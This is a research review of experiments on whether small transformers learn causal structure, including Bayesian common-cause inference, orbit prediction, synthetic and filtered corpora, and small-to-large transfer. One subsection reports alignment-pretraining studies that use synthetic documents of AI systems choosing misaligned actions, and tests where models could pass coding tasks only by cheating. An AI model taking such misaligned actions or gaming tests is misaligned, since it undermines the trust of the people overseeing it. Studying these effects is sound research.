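"Causal structure" can refer to the system that produced the data or to the network's own computation. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) calls these behind-data and within-model causality. The two kinds can run in opposite directions. If a patient record lists recovery before severity, a model that predicts severity has to pass information from recovery to severity, although severity affects recovery.

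Some experiments are designed so that a model must learn the causal graph to predict well. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) uses sequences in which each token depends only on the token at a fixed earlier position. For example, the fourth token might always depend on the second. The rule linking a token to its cause changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer the rule from the sequence itself, which requires pairing each token with the right earlier one.

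Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified two-layer transformer learns to do this when each position has at most one direct cause. Its first attention layer learns to match the graph's adjacency matrix, a table of which positions have arrows between them. Training strengthens the attention between two positions according to how much information their tokens carry about each other. Among the earlier tokens, the direct cause carries the most information about a token because the others are related to that token only through its direct cause. The second layer then finds earlier tokens whose direct cause had the same value as the last token in the prompt, much like the induction heads in the fragment-chaining experiments.

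This is a strong result about how training finds dependencies. But the graph here connects positions in the text, and attention moves information between positions, so the network can't predict well without reproducing the graph. Causes also always come first in the text, so its order gives the direction of every arrow. In ordinary prose, an effect may come before its cause, or the text may omit the cause.

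*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) also looks for causal structure among tokens. The researchers derive a separate causal graph from the model's attention pattern for each sequence of moves in Othello or chess. The model was more likely to produce a legal next move when the attention pattern implied a clear graph. This result is a correlation, since they did not edit the graph to test whether it affects the model's moves.

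Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, ask whether language models learn the statistical patterns that causal discovery needs. They prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of how tokens depend on earlier ones, given standard causal assumptions and the order of the tokens. They also test transformers on text from mixtures of Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the previous one. The models learned which tokens are independent once others are fixed, and they learned Markov exchangeability, which means that sequences with the same first token and the same transitions are equally likely. For example, ABAA and AABA are equally likely because both start with A and contain one AB, one BA and one AA.

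The transformers did this by ranking the possibilities correctly, without matching the exact probabilities. Rankings may be enough to suggest which tokens depend on which, but they cannot establish independence, which requires two probabilities to be equal. A model with only rankings also could not calculate the size of a treatment effect.

### Inferring a common cause from shuffled symbols

Mohammadpour and Franke designed their experiment so that a symbol's position would not reveal the graph. Each training sequence consists of triplets of symbols, and each triplet describes a cause X and its two effects, Y₁ ← X → Y₂. Every variable is either plus or minus. X is equally likely to be either, and each effect independently matches X with probability p. The program shuffles the three symbols, so the cause may come first, second or last.

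There are three such systems, or contexts, with p set to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each context has its own six symbols, one for each value of each variable. In one context, training skips the cause whenever it comes after both effects. The model can still learn how each effect relates to the cause in that context, but it has to learn from the other contexts how to combine two effects.

Take p = 0.8. Before any evidence, the odds that X is plus are 1 to 1. If Y₁ is plus, the odds become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If Y₂ is also plus, they multiply by 4 again, to 16 to 1. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each effect contributes a fixed amount, λ = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.39 here:

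| Effects seen | Log-odds that X is plus | Probability that X is plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| One plus | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Two plus | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| One plus, one minus | 0 | 0.50 |

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with two layers and 4,051 parameters. On the held-out cases, the models' error was roughly ten times their overall error, but far below that of a random baseline. Their predictions were also consistent with d-separation. Once the cause had appeared, changing the value of one effect barely changed the prediction for the other. Changing the value of the cause shifted that prediction by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60.

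The networks are small enough to follow the calculation:

1. Each symbol's embedding encodes its role. In all three contexts, the embeddings separated the cause from the effects and plus from minus, although the training text never labelled either.
2. One attention layer roughly averages the symbols seen so far in the triplet. Afterwards, one direction in the activations shows whether the evidence favours plus, minus or neither. Two agreeing effects give about the same reading as one.
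3. The final normalisation step supplies the strength of the evidence. It divides the activations by their overall size, which is smaller after two effects than after one, so the same reading produces larger log-odds.

In the held-out context, the activations shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the other contexts, so the log-odds after two agreeing effects fell short of 2λ. The method therefore transferred imperfectly. The attention pattern depended only on position, so a researcher looking for the causal graph there, as in Nichani and colleagues' experiment, would not have found it.

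Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the activations along the direction that encodes the evidence. If this direction really represents a belief about the common cause, the edit should change the predictions for both the cause and the effect that has not yet appeared. With p = 0.8 and one plus seen, the other effect should be plus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An edit that raises the probability of a positive cause from 0.80 to 0.94 should raise this figure to 0.76. The general rule is

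2P(Y₂ = plus) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P(X = plus) − 1)

After the edit, the models' two predictions changed together as Bayes' rule requires, to a close approximation, and the match was closest where p was highest. This is much better evidence than a probe could give, because the rule fixes in advance how the two predictions should be related.

It still doesn't show that the models represent X as a cause. If Y₁ caused X and X caused Y₂, with the same value of p, every possible triplet would have the same probability as before. A model therefore couldn't learn which graph was right from any amount of this training text, and Mohammadpour and Franke accept that the exact causal role of X cannot be recovered. The models represent a variable that makes the other two independent, and they update it correctly. X also has its own symbols and appears in every triplet, whereas real text may never mention a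 hidden cause.

### Forecasting weights that resemble a causal graph

Lade and colleagues hoped for something more ambitious, that the weights of any good forecaster would reveal the causal graph. They used Mamba, a non-transformer sequence network, and multiplied its input weights by its output weights to score each possible arrow. The scores matched the true graph well on simple simulated data, but the larger claims built on this result failed when the team added controls. One claim was that interventional data helped, but the apparent benefit came mostly from the confounds already described. The table lists three other claims that failed. It gives accuracy as the chance that a true arrow scores higher than an absent one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

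| Early claim | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The structure emerges because of Mamba's design | A plain linear network of similar capacity | The linear network did as well or better on all six synthetic datasets |
| The weights are a good way to recover the graph | Tuned standard regressions | The network recovered the graph better in 6 of 48 settings and never forecast better |
| The method works on a harder system with a known graph | Established causal discovery methods | Mamba scored 0.72, while the best method scored 0.99 |

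The linear network is the most instructive case because the product of its weights shows exactly how much each input affects each forecast. But an input can be useful for forecasting a series without being a cause of it. If a hidden variable affects one series today and another tomorrow, the first series helps to predict the second, even though changing the first would not affect the second.

In a test on climate records, Lade and colleagues also ran into a problem that an invented SCM avoids. Their original list of true arrows included two linking El Niño measurements to an opposite-signed index of the same phenomenon. Removing these two arrows dropped Granger causality, a classical method, from first place to last and raised the Mamba scores from fourth to first.

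Other researchers remain optimistic. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) recovers graphs by tracing a transformer's forecasts back to its inputs, and Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, recover them from the conditional independences that a next-token model has learned. These results are compatible with those of Lade and colleagues. Under suitable assumptions, such as no hidden confounders, an accurate forecaster contains enough information to recover a graph. But the researchers supply those assumptions, so a successful recovery doesn't show that the network distinguishes causes from useful predictors.

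### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and a program searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the same program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities,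 it found Newton's law.

One objection is that a planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the model couldn't have inferred the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again got a wrong law.

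Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, uses a model's outputs rather than its activations. It fine-tunes copies of the model on many small datasets whose answers depend only on the true state of the system. If the model learns in terms of that state, each copy should give the same answer for any two histories that lead to the same state. In the board game Othello, two such histories are different sequences of moves that produce the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70, the same as an untrained one.

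Another Othello experiment suggests why. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict the whole board, and the predicted boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of next moves. Next-token prediction had rewarded the models only for the information needed to choose a move. But these tests measure how readily a model reuses structure in a new task, so a low score doesn't prove that the original predictions made no use of the board.

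Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the model could see. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, it recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998).

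The model with the longer history also predicted better. It could extend an ellipse, as the astronomer Kepler did, without calculating any force, so accurate prediction did not require it to learn Newton's law. However, Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from linear probes, which cannot show that either model used the information the probes detected. In their simulation, the force depends only on the planet's current position, so a probe might recover it even from an untrained network, which would be a useful baseline.

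### What would justify saying that a model has a causal model

Showing that a model represents the causal graph internally takes more than good predictions and an accurate probe. The model should also answer questions about interventions correctly when correlation suggests the wrong answer, including for held-out systems. The probe should be clearly more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. Most importantly, editing one mechanism inside the network should change every answer that depends on it by the right amount and leave the other answers unchanged.

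In the patient SCM, suppose researchers find where a network stores the recovery rate for treated severe patients and change it from 0.4 to 0.6. The consequences follow from the SCM:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients observed to receive treatment | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Recovery if everyone were treated | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Recovery if no one were treated | 0.45 | 0.45 |
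| Share of treated patients who are severe | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A network that had memorised the four answers separately would probably not show this pattern. If many such edits worked for different mechanisms and in held-out systems, it would be reasonable to say that the network has a causal model of the patients.

Existing experiments meet parts of this standard. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) finds that patching a language model's activations can shift its predictions towards a different graph, even for connections absent from the prompt. However, the graph describes which words follow which rather than causal relations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte come closest for an SCM, since they edited a causal weight and the network's answers changed accordingly. A similar test could work on Mohammadpour and Franke's models if their training text included interventions in some contexts. Setting Y₁ to plus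 in a new context should leave the probability of a positive X at 0.5 if X is the common cause, but raise it to 0.8 if Y₁ causes X.

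## Settings between fully synthetic data and web text

Mohammadpour and Franke could trace how their networks combined evidence partly because the training text had only 18 symbols, all sampled from known systems. Web text has neither property. Researchers have tried designs in between, but with each gain in realism they know less about the data or have fewer exact answers. The table starts with the least realistic design. Its sizes and costs come from particular experiments, so they are only a rough guide.

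| Design | What the experimenter knows about the text | Exact answers | Prior knowledge | Model size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCM samples in a fixed format | Everything | Yes | None | 33 million parameters |
| Prose written from SCM samples | The values, but not everything the wording implies | Yes, if few samples are lost | Enters through the model that writes the prose | 13.5 hours to write 10,000 documents |
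| Stories from a template | The prompts that produced them | No | Enters through the model that writes the stories | Up to 33 million parameters |
| Filtered web text | Which topics are missing | For some questions, such as arithmetic | Elementary-school material | 5 billion parameters, 800 GPU-hours |
| Web text with insertions | The inserted 1 per cent | For questions about the insertions | Whatever the other 99 per cent contains | 124 million parameters |
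| Invented world given to a pretrained model | The facts of that world, but not the pretraining data | Yes, for those facts | Everything except the invented facts | Existing models, no training |
| Pretraining with some documents varied | Which documents were added or removed | No | Web text | 6.9 billion parameters, 20,000 GPU-hours per run |

### Prose written from causal samples

An experimenter can keep the SCM and have a language model rewrite each sample as ordinary prose. *CasualSynth* [sic] (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called CausalSynth. A program first samples the values and stores the noise so that it can also compute counterfactuals. A language model receives the values as a list of required facts and writes, for example, a clinical note. A checker then extracts the values from the note and compares them with the originals.

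The checker is necessary because the language model often changes the facts. If the SCM produces someone with a high income who spends little, the model may write that they spend a lot, since high income and high spending usually appear together in its training text. Cheng and colleagues call this the semantic backdoor. The name refers to backdoor paths in causal graphs, which cause confounding, not to hidden triggers planted by an attacker.

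Throwing away the notes that fail the check creates another problem. On ALARM, a 37-variable network for monitoring intensive-care patients, Llama-3.1-70B got every value right on the first attempt in 82 per cent of typical cases but only 18 per cent of atypical ones. Its overall success rate of 66 per cent implies that about a quarter of the cases were atypical. (The paper elsewhere gives 6 per cent, which doesn't fit.) If the experimenter discards the failures, atypical cases make up only about 7 per cent of the remaining notes. In general,

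share of case v in the corpus ∝ P(v) × φ(v)

where P(v) is the probability of the case under the SCM and φ(v) is the chance that the language model manages to write it up correctly. The corpus matches the SCM only if φ is the same for every case.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a correlation. In the patient SCM, 45 per cent of treated patients and 65 per cent of untreated patients recover. Suppose the language model that writes the notes is biased towards treatment working, so that its notes pass the check 82 per cent of the time when a patient's outcome fits that bias and 18 per cent of the time when it doesn't. In the notes that pass, 79 per cent of treated patients and 29 per cent of untreated patients recover. Each of these notes is accurate, but a model trained on them would learn the wrong association, and an experimenter who compared its answers with the SCM would wrongly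 attribute the error to the model instead of the corpus.

CausalSynth reduces this bias by keeping the sampled values after a failure, telling the language model which ones it got wrong and asking for a new version. Within ten attempts, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 99 per cent of typical cases and 88 per cent of atypical ones. At these rates, the patient notes would show recovery in 48 per cent of treated and 62 per cent of untreated patients, close to the truth. The system also records the cases that never succeed, so the experimenter can correct for them. The smaller Llama-3-8B reached only 58 per cent on atypical cases after ten attempts, or 74 per cent when the prompt included three similar cases that had already passed the check.

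Some errors get past the checker. In a test of the free-text parts of the notes, 1.8 per cent of accepted samples contained a factual error that a human annotator noticed. The checker looks only for the listed values, so a note could report them correctly and still add that the patient recovered "thanks to the treatment". This would introduce a causal claim that the experimenter had not chosen, which matters when the experiment tests whether a model can infer causes that the text never states.

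Cheng and colleagues report that their data have the independences the causal graph requires, but they tested the sampled values, before the language model had written anything. They also did not train a model on the prose. Their method produces 12.4 cases a minute. At that speed, a training set of a million documents, the number Prystawski and colleagues generated for each graph, would take about eight weeks.

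### Stories with the same structure but different vocabulary

Prose also differs from fixed-format samples in how easily a small model can learn it. Very small models can write coherent text after training on TinyStories, a synthetic corpus of children's stories, and some researchers have credited this to its simple language. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested this in *Readability ≠ Learnability* by generating two corpora of about a billion tokens each. The prompts for both used the same story template, but one set asked for a young child's vocabulary and the other for a college-educated adult's. A standard readability formula put the children's stories at a US grade level of 2.2 and the adult stories at 9.6.

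Models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters wrote about equally coherent text whether they were trained on stories for adults or for children, as judged by Llama-3.1-70B. On prompts from the adult corpus, a 33-million-parameter model scored about as high as Llama-3.1-70B. Small models can therefore learn to write coherently without training on simple language.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick suggest that the benefit comes from repetition. They divided the coherence of each model's output by the coherence of its training text. The ratio was close to 1 for synthetic corpora but much lower for web corpora, which contain far more distinct word sequences. This evidence is weaker than their evidence against readability, because all the repetitive corpora came from language models and all the varied ones from the web. Any other difference between the two kinds of text could explain the result.

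The models' coherence dropped sharply on prompts from most other corpora, even other synthetic ones. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick think the repetition that made the text easy to learn probably also caused this drop.

### A web corpus limited to elementary school

Researchers can also start from real web pages and remove what they don't want a model to learn. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, down to material for US pupils from kindergarten to grade 5. They removed pages with too many words that people usually learn after the age of 12, used classifiers to estimate each page's grade level, and deleted pages with algebraic notation or terms typical of later grades. This left 88 billion tokens. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model from scratch on these tokens and a control model in the same way on unfiltered pages.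 Training the model on filtered pages took 100 hours on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

The filter was deliberately strict. On one set of graded texts, it kept about 35 per cent of elementary passages and none of the harder ones. On another, it kept 2.5 per cent of 6,000 harder passages, but only three of the passages it kept contained advanced concepts. A search of the final corpus for 126 advanced terms found them in 0.09 per cent of passages, or about 79 million tokens if those passages are of average length.

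Li and colleagues then tried to push the model beyond grade 5 mathematics:

- Increasing its size from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters improved its elementary mathematics and helped a little in grades 6 and 7, where problems overlap with elementary arithmetic. It had essentially no effect in grade 8.
- Reinforcement learning on problems from all grades helped no more than reinforcement learning on elementary problems alone.
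- Three worked examples in the prompt gave no improvement beyond grade 5.

Even with 1,024 attempts at each grade 8 problem, the model solved fewer than half as many as the control. Li and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data was the limiting factor in these tests. This is convincing because the control had the same size and training method and did improve substantially with reinforcement learning.

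It is less clear why the model failed. The filter removed advanced vocabulary and notation along with advanced ideas, so the model may not have understood the questions. Explanations in the prompt didn't change its answers at all, which suggests it made little use of them. Li and colleagues accept that in-context learning may be weaker in a model of this size. A clearer test would remove one method from the corpus but keep the words needed to ask about it.

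Other corpora are restricted in different ways. Li and colleagues mention BabyLM, which limits the amount of text, and a model trained only on English from before 1931. In all of these designs, the experimenter knows roughly what is missing but not everything that the remaining text implies. For example, elementary-school pages contain many statements about causes, but there is no SCM that gives the right answers to questions about them.

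### Small insertions into web text

Adding text gives more precise control than removing it. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens from the web corpus FineWeb. They picked the nine grammatical constructions on which the model did worst in BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. In one pair, "It's himself that Robert praised" is grammatical and "It's himself that praised Robert" is not.

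They trained a new model for each construction, replacing 1 per cent of the web text with synthetic documents. These read like news stories, recipes or legal texts, and each included a sentence with the target construction. A million synthetic tokens contained only about 3,000 such sentences. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the nine constructions, where random guessing would score 50.

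| Grammatical example | Web text only | 1% untargeted synthetic text | 0.01% targeted | 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's himself that Robert praised | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 78.9 |
| Only the guests who Ann invited have ever complained | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 69.4 |
| Has Ann ever complained? | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 44.2 |
| The women who helped Tom praised themselves | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 46.0 |

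Accuracy improved on eight of the nine constructions. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that the main obstacle had been a lack of examples, not the design of the network. This is clearest for "It's himself", where about 30 example sentences, each shown to the model 20 times, nearly doubled its accuracy. When the inserted sentences targeted other constructions, accuracy on "It's himself" was between 28 and 51 per cent.

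The overall result is less impressive than eight out of nine suggests. Two of the eight constructions stayed below 50 per cent and two others ended at about 52, so on those four the model may have lost a wrong preference without learning the rule. For "only", insertions aimed at other constructions also raised accuracy, from 21 per cent to between 26 and 45, so part of the 48-point gain may have come from something other than the target sentences. The score also fell from 42 to 31 per cent when the targeted share rose from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, so repeating the runs with different random seeds would be useful.

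The tests use the same sentence patterns as the insertions, with different words, so they measure a fairly narrow kind of generalisation. But if 30 sentences in 100 million tokens can make such a difference, the few advanced passages missed by a filter like Li and colleagues' might matter too.

The same method could work for causal questions. An experimenter could add documents sampled from an SCM with invented variable names to a corpus, holding out some pairs. The model would learn ordinary language from the rest of the corpus. Feng and colleagues took a step towards this by inserting invented causal relations.

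### Invented worlds for pretrained models

For a model already trained on web text, researchers can write about a world that is absent from its training data. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) used 161,000 facts from the database Wikidata to generate two matching sets of more than 6,000 linked pages. One set uses real names, such as Geoffrey Hinton and the University of Toronto, and the other replaces them with invented ones, such as Caleb Ardent and the University of Metrovale. The sentences and links are otherwise the same. Unlike the placeholders in Yu and Zhou's tests, the invented names still show what kind of thing they refer to, so the questions remain readable.

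Gu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,200 questions that require combining facts from several pages, such as who an actor's city of birth is named after. They did not train the models further. They define the knowledge advantage as the score with real names minus the score with invented ones.

With no pages to consult, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real world and almost zero on the invented one, which confirms that they could not recall the invented facts. The advantage then depended on how they got the pages:

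- A single search before answering raised both scores but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini.
- Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap, by 5.2 and 10.3 points.
- When the researchers supplied all the necessary pages along with some irrelevant ones, the models did as well or better with invented names.

So the models could reason about unfamiliar names once they had the right pages. Much of their difficulty came from the search system, which also used a language model and was worse at finding those pages in the invented world. In a test that only compared scores after a search, this might have looked like weak reasoning.

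In a second task, models had to get from one page to another by following links. GPT-5-mini's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher with real names when it could see only the links. Letting it read the text of each page reduced the gap by 9.3 points. Familiar names help because a model can use them to guess where a link might lead.

This design gives exact answers and works with current models, but it tests how models use facts in their context, not what they generalised from training. The facts come from a knowledge graph, whose links are relations such as "was born in" rather than causes, so the pages also don't define the effect of an intervention.

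### Varying what a model reads about AI

In the most realistic settings, researchers pretrain whole models on web text and change only the documents on one subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a later stage called midtraining. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

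One model saw ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. Two more had ordinary web text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, in which AI systems facing a difficult choice acted either well (aligned) or badly (misaligned). The test questions described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. For the "article" questions, the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The "textbook" questions had no matching documents, so they tested generalisation. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices:

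| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 |

Adding aligned examples had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. A model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time, so even the 51 per cent figure doesn't show a preference for it. Removing AI discussion lowered the rate, but it also removed a lot of other information about AI, so the loss of bad examples may not fully explain the drop.

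The effect of the aligned examples persisted after further training on conversations and human-style preferences. When the prompt also asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding the examples only in the last 1 per cent of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. However, Tice and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds because of the cost, and the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

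OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the approach on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training and no safety training.

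On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the models trained on the aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored similarly, and both did as well as or better than the model trained without extra documents. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

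OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped in conversations by making alignment a more prominent topic, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. Without the comparison with misaligned documents, the researchers might have credited the improvement to the good examples. But the results don't refute Tice and colleagues, who used about 16 times as much synthetic text and added it throughout pretraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed on whether such effects survive later training.

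In both studies, the researchers chose which documents to add, so they can estimate how those documents affect a model's behaviour. But the documents don't come from an SCM, so there is no ideal predictor to show what a model should have concluded from them. A drop from 45 to 9 per cent shows that the model changed, but not whether it inferred a general rule about how AI systems behave or learned to recognise the kind of answer that the documents favoured.

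## Whether results from small models hold for models trained on the web

Many of the models in these experiments have fewer than 100 million parameters and have read nothing but generated text. Suppose one of them shows an effect, such as Prystawski and colleagues' finding that writing out intermediate steps helps when each training document covers closely related variables. To infer that the same thing happens in a model trained on the web, one has to accept four premises:

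- The synthetic text shares with web text the property that produces the effect.
- The learner and its training objective are alike in the ways that matter.
- The effect persists in larger models trained on more data.
- Nothing else in web text cancels it.

If any of these is false, the small-model result may be entirely correct and still not apply.

### Whether the texts are alike where it matters

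Prystawski and colleagues' documents are lists of values. A web page about salt and blood pressure also contains arguments, repetition and perhaps a full explanation of how salt leads to strokes. A model trained on such pages could learn to write out steps just by imitating people who do so, regardless of how the facts are spread across pages.

For a result to carry over, synthetic and web text only need to share the property that produces the effect, and a good control helps to identify that property. When Prystawski and colleagues grouped variables by the wrong graph but kept the format, the benefit of writing out steps disappeared. Researchers can then look for the same property in web text. Yang and colleagues' filtered questions show that real corpora keep some related facts apart, but not how much of the benefit of written steps in web-trained models comes from this separation.

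### Whether the learner and its training are alike

After pretraining, developers usually train a deployed model further by rewarding it for good outputs. Most of the small models are trained only to predict the next token, often on data with far more repetition than web text, as in Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment.

But small models and models trained on the web are pretrained with a similar network and the same penalty, so a result about pretraining could still apply to a base model, meaning one with no training after pretraining. Limiting the inference to base models makes it safer but narrower, because most people use models that have had later training. Even with the same network and penalty, the stage at which a model learns something can matter, as it did for the facts in Balesni and colleagues' experiments.

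### Whether the effect survives scale

Developers routinely use small experiments to make decisions about large models, but *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that the results are not always reliable. On some benchmarks, models score above chance only after training with a lot of computing power, so a small model's failure on them can't be used to predict how a large model will do.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that poor tuning causes much of the difficulty in predicting how large models will behave from small ones. They used models with 4 million to 34 million parameters to predict the loss (the average prediction penalty) of models with up to 268 million. For each size they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They saw no regular relationship between size and loss with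 4 combinations per size, but a clear one with 64, and one that gave accurate predictions with 256. Small models are also harder to tune. About 8 per cent of random combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. An experimenter who tries only one or two combinations on a tiny model may therefore mistake bad tuning for a limit of the model.

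This defence covers only some small experiments. Lourie and colleagues treat a lower loss as a sign of greater ability, which they consider valid only when the training data stay the same. They accept that small experiments have limited power to predict large-scale results when the data change, as the data must in experiments on what a model learns from different kinds of text. Researchers who use causal graphs partly avoid this problem by measuring abilities directly, but abilities change less regularly with scale than loss does. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably.

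Prystawski and colleagues' result held across a roughly twentyfold range of model sizes, but the largest model had 87 million parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 90 times larger. Xun tried to repeat the test of competing evidence with a model of 0.93 billion parameters, but the results were inconclusive.

### Whether other text cancels the effect

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts of the form "name is description" could not produce the name when given the description. Web text can hide this limitation because many well-known facts appear there in both orders, so a model trained on it could answer in both directions without being able to reverse a fact it had seen in only one.

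Facts that web text states mostly in one order can help show whether the small-model results hold. *The Reversal Curse* offers tentative evidence from leading models of 2023, which were better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity from the parent. The paper suggests this is because pretraining text mentions the parent first less often. It also cites a study that used influence functions and found the same problem in pretraining. The celebrity test is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiments, because the models had probably read far less about the parents than about their children.

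*The Factorization Curse* (2024) tested for the effect in increasingly realistic experiments, including one that simulates fine-tuning on specialised knowledge. It attributes the failure to next-token prediction and found that training objectives that don't depend on token order reduced it considerably. A failure first isolated with invented facts therefore also appeared in more natural settings, but how often users encounter it depends on what else is in the model's training data.

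### What one small result can establish

Prystawski and colleagues' experiment could support four different conclusions, and the evidence for them is far from equal.

*An ability can arise from such data.* The experiment establishes this, since the models generated useful intermediate variables without having seen any worked solutions.

The experiment provides good evidence that, in its own setting, a property of the data is sufficient for written steps to beat direct prediction. Documents that covered true neighbourhoods produced this result, given this network, enough attempts and strong links between the variables.

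The control with wrongly grouped variables shows that the property was necessary in this kind of corpus, but it doesn't rule out that steps can help for other reasons. For example, steps also help with long multiplication, where the difficulty is the amount of calculation rather than how facts are spread across documents.

The experiment alone can't show that the property explains why a particular deployed model benefits from written steps. That would require evidence that the model's training text had the property and that changing the property would change the benefit.

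Small experiments are most useful for refuting claims that something is impossible. One clear counterexample, even from an artificial test, disproves the claim that language models can never combine two separately learned facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues provided such a counterexample by showing that Llama 3 8B could name the creator of an invented person's favourite programming language.

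A failure is weaker evidence, as the rest of their study illustrates. The models failed to combine two invented facts. In the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss on correct answers stayed about as high as on randomly shuffled ones throughout training. The researchers then tried two repairs on Llama, and neither worked. One trained only the early layers on the first kind of fact and only later layers on the second kind, so that the two lookups could happen in the right order. The other added a penalty that pushed the network to represent the intermediate person internally.

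Replacing one invented fact with a natural one was enough to get some correct answers, although the earlier failures had made a general limit look plausible. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial set-ups can cause spurious failures and that memorisation can cause spurious successes. Establishing a general limit takes a proof, such as the causal hierarchy theorem, and a proof applies only where its assumptions hold.

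### Training on synthetic sequences before text

Some researchers test transfer directly by training a model on synthetic sequences first and on ordinary text afterwards. They call the first stage pre-pretraining.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on web text. In the bracket language that worked best, every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. Grammatical links between words can also nest and cross. After about 30 million tokens of brackets, a model with 1 billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model trained only on web text reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33 per cent.

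Several controls suggest that the structure of the strings mattered:

- Random strings made the later learning of text worse.
- Strings whose second half copied the first did not improve the prediction of text.
- Imitation bracket strings, which matched the real ones only in how often single tokens, pairs or triples occurred, worked less well than the real ones.

Too much training on brackets was also harmful. To test whether the model reused what it had learned from brackets, Hu and colleagues found the half of its attention heads that mattered most for them. After training on text, the model predicted text better with only those heads than with a random half. However, the larger test used only about 1.6 tokens of text per parameter, far below the 20 or so that researchers often recommend, so the saving might shrink with longer training.

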